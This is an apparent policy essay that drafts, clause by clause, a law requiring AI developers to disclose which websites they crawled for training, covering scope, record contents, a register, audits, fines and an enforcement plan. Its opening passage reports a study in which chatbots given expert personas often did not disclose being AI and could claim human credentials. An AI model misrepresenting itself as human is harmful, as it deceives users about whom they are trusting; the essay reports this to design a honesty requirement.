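A chatbot is just as easy to question. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Diep gave 16 open models professional roles, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, and asked them about the source of their expertise. Depending on the model family, they disclosed that they were AI in 2.8% to 73.6% of answers. In a further experiment, adding explicit permission to disclose this raised the rate from 23.7% to 65.8%. The result therefore depends heavily on the instructions a firm gives its chatbot, which the firm can change quickly.

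A low score doesn't prove a breach of Article 50, because the provider can meet the duty with a notice on the screen. The Act requires clear information only by the time of the first interaction, so a provider could show one short line when a conversation opens and then let the bot claim years of surgical practice. A drafter can close this gap by requiring the chatbot to answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is human, which an inspector can test by asking.

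## Drafting an AI disclosure rule, clause by clause

Suppose a legislator wants AI developers to disclose which web pages they collected to train their models, and starts with a sentence close to California's: "A developer shall post a high-level summary of the data it used to train its model." A developer could comply by posting "text from the public internet". Nobody could prove the answer was inadequate, because the sentence doesn't specify who should be able to use the summary, or for what.

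### Choosing the user

Two American law professors doubt that such a rule is worth writing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of three US states, found several hundred that mandate disclosures, and surveyed the research on whether they work. They concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". Lawmakers must choose the right facts, firms must assemble and present them, and readers must find them, understand them and apply them to an unfamiliar decision. If seven such steps each succeeded 80% of the time, independently, all seven would succeed only 21% of the time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure laws can crowd out better rules. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, went further, writing that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

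Fung, Weil and colleagues argued in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004) that disclosure works when people receive the facts at the time and place of a choice they already make, and when firms notice the change in their behaviour. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Early research found that restaurants with high grades earned more, those with a C earned less, kitchens became cleaner, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell, though later researchers have disputed the last finding. Disclosure of medical errors failed because errors are hard to define and easy to conceal, and because most patients follow their doctor's advice and can't shop around.

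In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 policies and conceded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* responds to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, accusing them of ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notice that a firm gives to a person facing an unfamiliar choice, and a chatbot user reading about training data fits that description well. Even a user who understood the summary might have no alternative to switch to, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, every model that writes news well may have needed copyrighted text. Website owners can do more with the information. They can block a crawler the same day they learn its name, and a publisher that finds its site on a list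 can ask for a licence or call a lawyer. The first clause should therefore name website owners as the intended users of the disclosure.

> *Clause 1.* The purpose of this rule is to let a website's owner, or anyone acting for the owner, find out whether a developer collected pages from the site to train a model, and prevent further collection.

This purpose leaves out people who worry about their personal data or the pay of data labelers. They need different facts, and Shen and colleagues warn that a disclosure aimed at too many goals may confuse everyone. A legislator who wants to address those concerns should write a separate duty for each.

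### Who must file, and for which models

A drafter can set a threshold by revenue or computing power, or let each firm decide whether the rule applies to it. New York City let employers decide whether its rule on hiring software applied to them, and fewer than 5% of those checked had published an audit. A developer might also buy its web pages from a contractor and say truthfully that it runs no crawler, or it might file nothing and wait. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

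> *Clause 2.* This rule applies to every developer that offers a generative AI model to the public here, wherever its offices are. A developer that crawled web pages for training, or had someone else do so, must file a record. Every other developer must file a signed statement that it did neither. If a developer disputes whether it must file, the regulator decides, and the developer may appeal to a court.

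The statement takes minutes to write, and a false one is much easier to punish than silence.

The next choice is how many models one document may cover. Google files one summary for a whole family of models, even though it says their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral file separately for models within a family, and their summaries often show important differences. But separate filing creates a lot of paperwork for firms that release models every few weeks, and it gives them a reason to call a new model a version of an old one. A drafter can avoid both problems by attaching the disclosure to the crawl and having each model's summary refer to it.

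> *Clause 3.* For each calendar quarter, a developer must file one record for the pages it collected. For each model, under the name the public knows it by, the developer must list every record whose pages it used. The list for a modified model must include every record on the original model's list.

If a developer releases five models trained on the same pages, it writes one record and five short lists. The quarterly limit prevents it from filing a single record covering 2013 to 2026.

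### What a record must contain

Under the EU template, developers list the top 10% of crawled domains, and MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that developers were unsure what that covers. Even with a perfect list, the owner of a missing site can't tell whether the developer took nothing from it or just took less than it did from the listed sites.

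A threshold based on share of the training data would be worse than a fixed one. Suppose a newspaper has 20,000 articles of 800 tokens each, or 16 million tokens. In a crawl of 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.00016%. A rule that required developers to list every domain above 0.01% would produce at most 10,000 names and omit the newspaper. A fixed threshold of one million tokens would include it, and an owner whose domain was missing would know that the developer had taken less than that from it. This list could have at most 10 million entries, which at 30 characters each would fill 300 megabytes, a size software can easily search.

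Developers can evade a disclosure rule by padding the required list as well as by shortening it. After US law made sesame an allergen that food labels must declare, more products listed it, because a firm that over-reports is less likely to face a penalty. A developer could similarly list much of the web. If the rule also requires each domain's share of the crawl, the developer would have to invent numbers to pad the list.

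The other likely evasion is vague wording. The lab found that Anthropic said it collected "some data" up to a given date, and that Microsoft said it "may" use certain measures to filter illegal content. A reader can't tell from either answer what happened to a particular page.

> *Clause 4.* Each record must give:
> (a) the name that each crawler, including a contractor's, shows to websites, and its first and last dates of collection;
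> (b) the name and exact version of any dataset that someone else compiled, and where the public can inspect it;
> (c) every domain from which the developer collected more than one million tokens, with its share of the crawl to one significant figure.
> Each answer must state what the developer did. Describing kinds of websites does not answer (c).

> *Clause 5.* The owner of any domain may ask through the regulator's register whether the developer collected pages from that domain. The developer must answer yes or no within ten working days.

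Clause 5 is for the small sites that clause 4 leaves out. It makes binding what the European Commission only recommends.

### Where the record goes

EU summaries are hard to find partly because providers put them on obscure pages and partly, as Blankvoort and colleagues found, because of their titles. Microsoft and Hugging Face both called theirs "Data Summary", which readers could confuse with other documentation. Hugging Face's summary was otherwise good, but it was on an interactive page that was hard to save. A fixed label and location would remove these obstacles.

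> *Clause 6.* The developer must file each record in the regulator's register. It must link to the record, under the words "Web pages used for training", from the foot of its home page and from every page where it offers the model. It may not put the link behind a login or hide the page from search engines.

The drafter must also choose between free text and fixed fields. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the EU template's narrative answers varied so much that the summaries were much harder to compare. Fixed fields alone aren't enough, since YouTube entered a link where a template required numbers, and the Transparency Database accepted records with impossible dates, so the register should check each file on arrival.

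> *Clause 7.* The regulator sets the file format and offers a free tool for checking files. The register rejects a file that has an empty field, an impossible date or a link in place of data. A developer with nothing to report in a field writes "none". The register keeps every version, even after the developer withdraws the model or leaves the market.

A developer might still file a valid record full of false or incomplete entries, which no format can prevent.

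### Verification and secrecy

The simplest check is a signature from a senior manager, but hospitals sign for their price files and CMS has never fined one for inaccurate data. A paid auditor is a stronger check only if the developer doesn't choose them. Random sampling by the regulator works, but regulators tend to stop doing it. Shen and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food labels in 1994 and found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped sampling.

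A small sample is enough to check web crawls. If a developer had left out 1% of the domains above the threshold, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of missing every omission (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample must come from the developer's crawl logs, so a developer could cheat by editing them. To detect this, the regulator can run a few hundred ordinary-looking websites, note which crawlers visit, and look for those visits in the logs. This test would miss a crawler that hides its identity, and only an employee is likely to report one.

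> *Clause 8.* The developer must keep its crawl logs for five years. Each year the regulator, or an auditor it appoints and pays from a levy on developers, compares 300 randomly chosen domains in the logs with the published record.

A developer will claim that some of this is secret. Under SB 53, developers decide what to redact, and readers can't check their reasons. Website owners can already see crawler names in their own logs, so those are hardly secret, and the version number of a public archive reveals little. But a competitor could use the domain list to find unusual sources. A developer could also file thousands of claims to keep the regulator busy, so the clause needs to limit the number of claims.

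> *Clause 9.* A developer may ask to withhold up to 50 entries under clause 4(c) from each record. It must give the regulator the full record and explain the specific harm that publishing each entry would cause. The regulator decides within 30 days. The public record must show how many entries are withheld and their combined share of the crawl.

### Deadlines, fines and revision

The EU summary is rightly due by the day a provider releases its model, but a firm could put it off for months by calling the release a "preview". The year-long grace period led most large developers to wait until its last day to comply. By comparison, CMS gave hospitals only three months when it last changed the requirements for their price files.

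> *Clause 10.* The record is due on the first day that anyone outside the developer and its contractors can use the model, under whatever name. The register stamps the date of filing. Enforcement begins three months after this rule takes effect.

California's AB 2013 shows what to avoid when drafting penalties. It has no penalty of its own, and Shen and colleagues note that a case under the state's unfair competition law could bring at most $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself caused them to lose money. Full disclosure, by contrast, could invite a copyright suit, so a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

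For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the size of the fine changes this calculation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover at more than €9 billion, which implies turnover above €300 billion. If each of the 14 Google models that the lab lists as lacking a summary counted as one violation at $2,500, the total would be $35,000, about three seconds of the company's revenue.

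If publishing a full domain list would cost Alphabet €500 million in licences and lawsuits (an invented figure), a 5.6% chance of the EU's maximum fine of €9 billion would be enough to deter it from withholding the list. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the fine were €120 million, as it was for X, Alphabet would save €380 million by withholding the list, even if it were certain to be fined. A regulator therefore needs a set rate as well as a high ceiling. At 0.01% of turnover per day, Alphabet would owe €30 million a day, pass €500 million on the 17th day and reach €9 billion on the 300th. A developer with a turnover of €10 million would owe €1,000 a day and at most €300,000. The AI Act's ceiling for that developer is €15 million, more than a year's turnover, although the Commission would have to fine it proportionately.

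> *Clause 11.* For each day that any record is missing or the register has rejected it, the developer owes 0.01% of its group's worldwide annual turnover, up to 3%. The charge runs from the due date or, for other faults, from 30 days after the regulator describes the fault in writing. For a false statement, the regulator may impose up to 3% of that turnover at once.

The charge is the same however many records are missing, so the developer must file all of them to stop it. The register rejects any file with a blank field, which alerts an honest developer to the omission and lets it correct the file the same day.

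The last clause covers the template itself. The EU's explanatory notice allowed the Commission to review the template before enforcement began but did not require it to. Such options tend to go unused. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, finds that disclosure laws usually follow a scandal, after which public attention fades. The few firms that pay for the disclosure keep lobbying, while the many people who benefit are rarely organised. The US law on toxic pollution, for example, let manufacturers change how they estimated their releases without telling anyone.

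US rules on company accounts still improved over seven decades, because investors organised and new scandals kept exposing loopholes. The chapter also found that rules last longer when some of the disclosing firms gain from them. Nvidia and Adobe already give outsiders usable information about their crawling, so they might support a rule requiring their competitors to do the same.

> *Clause 12.* By 1 March each year the regulator must test the template with website owners and either amend it or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged. For one year after an amendment, the regulator must score records against both the old and new versions.

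Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the AI Office replaced the exact quantities it had proposed with broad ranges. Critics of that choice could reopen it at a yearly review.

### What transfers from older laws

| Design feature | Where regulators tried it | What it changed | Does it transfer to AI training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-ease rule | French cookie screens | In polls, the share who say they refuse rose from 22% to 37% | With changes, for findability only |
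| Ban on hiding pages from search engines | US hospital prices | Nobody measured it | As it is |
| Fixed template | US hospital prices, DSA reports | Hospitals' full compliance rose from 21.1% to 49% by a campaign group's count | As it is |
| Central register | DSA moderation decisions | Researchers found a 176-fold gap at YouTube | With changes: it must reject bad files |
| State-run request channel | Californian data brokers | At least one broker deleted data for 99% of users | With changes: for questions, not deletion |
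| API | Ad archives, bank accounts | X's still failed 17 months after the duty began, while open banking works imperfectly | Not at all for the data, as it is for the register |
| Cross-check of two disclosures | DSA reports and database | Four of nine series agreed within about 9%, and the others stood out | With changes: server logs replace one disclosure |
| Independent audit | DSA, New York hiring software | Auditors found some faults and missed obvious ones | With changes: the regulator appoints the auditor |
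| Signed statement | US hospital prices | Nobody measured it | As it is, if the regulator also samples |
| Fines that grow with size | US hospital prices | Estimated compliance rose from 27% to 70% as several changes took effect together | With changes: a daily share of turnover |
| Fixed enforcement date | EU training data summaries | Published summaries rose from 5 to 39 in about seven months | As it is |
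| Regular revision | US hospital prices | Closed known loopholes, sometimes years late | As it is |

Of the requirements for advertising archives, the API transfers worst to training data. An advertising archive contains material that advertisers have already shown to the public, so an API can safely return all of it. Training data contains other people's books, articles and personal details, and an API that returned them would publish them again. A more modest API could tell an author whether a given text is in the data, but it would need a definition of a match. Shen and colleagues explain that a search for identical phrases misses paraphrases and translations, and that a model can produce a passage that was never in its training data. Clause 5 avoids this difficulty by using domains, which crawl logs record exactly, but it misses copies on other people's websites. An author who needs more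 can still sue, and a US court has allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data.

Deletion also transfers badly. A data broker can erase a row in a table, but according to Shen and colleagues, a developer that removes a text from a trained model can't guarantee what the model will produce afterwards. The equal-ease rule fails because there is no document that a developer wants the public to read and that anyone could compare with its domain list. Clause 6 can still require the record to be as easy to reach as the page where the developer sells the model.

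### Costs and objections

*Small developers.* The good summaries from small teams are weaker evidence than they seem that small developers can comply, because most of those teams did no crawling of their own. Under the draft, a developer that trained only on published archives has to name them with their versions, which takes little work. A small developer that runs its own crawler has to produce a list and keep its logs, and storing the logs costs real money. The free checking tool helps, and outside advice could too. The Apertus team told Blankvoort and colleagues that their list of checks might help small and open developers fill in a summary. If the logs still proved too costly, the regulator could shorten the five-year retention period for small developers before exempting them altogether.

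A developer would lose some trade secrecy, because a competitor could copy its domain list and crawl the same sites. It would keep the more valuable secrets, because the draft doesn't ask how it filtered the pages, how often it trained on each one, or what it paid for licences. The risk that publishers might sue is a drawback of the rule rather than a trade secret, and clause 11 has to outweigh it.

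*Compelled speech.* In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI argues that requiring even a high-level summary violates the First Amendment. US courts generally accept a duty to state plain facts about one's own product more readily than a duty to express an opinion, so the draft requires names, dates and quantities. AB 2013 also requires developers to state whether a dataset contains copyrighted material. A US drafter should omit this requirement, because the answer can require a legal judgement and gives an owner almost no information, since copyright covers nearly every article from the moment its author writes it. The draft still requires much more detail than AB 2013, so it would probably be harder to defend in court.

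A developer's threat to leave a market over disclosure rules is credible, because Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU when disclosure became burdensome. Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* describes an open letter in which 49 signatories, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, warned that companies would not develop and deploy generative AI in Europe unless regulators made it easier to use European data. The letter was about permission to use data, which matters far more to a developer than a duty to describe it. When the EU's duty to summarize training data became enforceable, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published summaries and stayed. Most of those summaries were vague, so this is evidence only that developers will accept a weak duty. A legislator could reduce the risk of developers leaving by phasing in clause 4(c), starting with a threshold of ten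 million tokens.

### The first six months of enforcement

An enforcer starts with few staff and many cases. Christoph cites a study that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models in the EU. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office was expected to begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security, so it has to divide its attention between those issues and training data. The workload is still manageable. In early December the lab's tracker had 80 summaries and 46 models without one. At two working days each, two people could finish these 126 cases in six months.

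1. *Week 1.* Compare the register with the models on sale, and write the same day to every developer whose record is missing or rejected. Software can do the comparison, so nobody has to decide whom to suspect.
2. *Weeks 2 to 4.* Send all large developers the same short questions about their crawlers, contractors, archive versions and number of domains above the threshold. Christoph recommends such a routine start for the EU because it reveals gaps before they become accepted practice. In the EU, a provider that ignores a formal request faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the disclosure duty itself.
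3. *Month 2.* Open the complaint channels. The Commission has three, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*: one for the public, one for companies that build on a provider's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Ask website owners to attach their server logs, and group the complaints by crawler.
4. *Month 3.* Sample 300 domains from the logs of the three developers with the most complaints and two others chosen at random. If the enforcer followed complaints alone, a developer that nobody had noticed would run no risk.
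5. *Months 3 and 4.* Describe each fault to the developer in writing and allow 30 days to correct it. Keep a public list of what each developer corrected and when, because a fault that survives a clear notice is the best available evidence of malicious compliance.
6. *Month 4.* Publish a reasoned decision on the field that most developers got wrong. If that is the domain list, state whether a description such as "news sites" is an answer, so that other developers can correct their records without waiting for a letter.
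7. *Month 5.* Collect the daily charges for missing records, which need no investigation. The Commission imposed no DSA fines in the first year, and Christoph thinks platforms took the law seriously anyway once they saw formal requests and preliminary findings. X's continuing faults are a reason not to rely on that. If a developer offers to settle a more complicated case, accept only promises with dates, and publish them. The AI Act's own procedure for binding commitments covers systemic risks, so the training data rule needs a separate power.
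8. *Month 6.* Publish the results for every developer, including late answers to website owners and the outcome of each sample. Then list the faults that the template allowed, and begin the first review under clause 12 with those.
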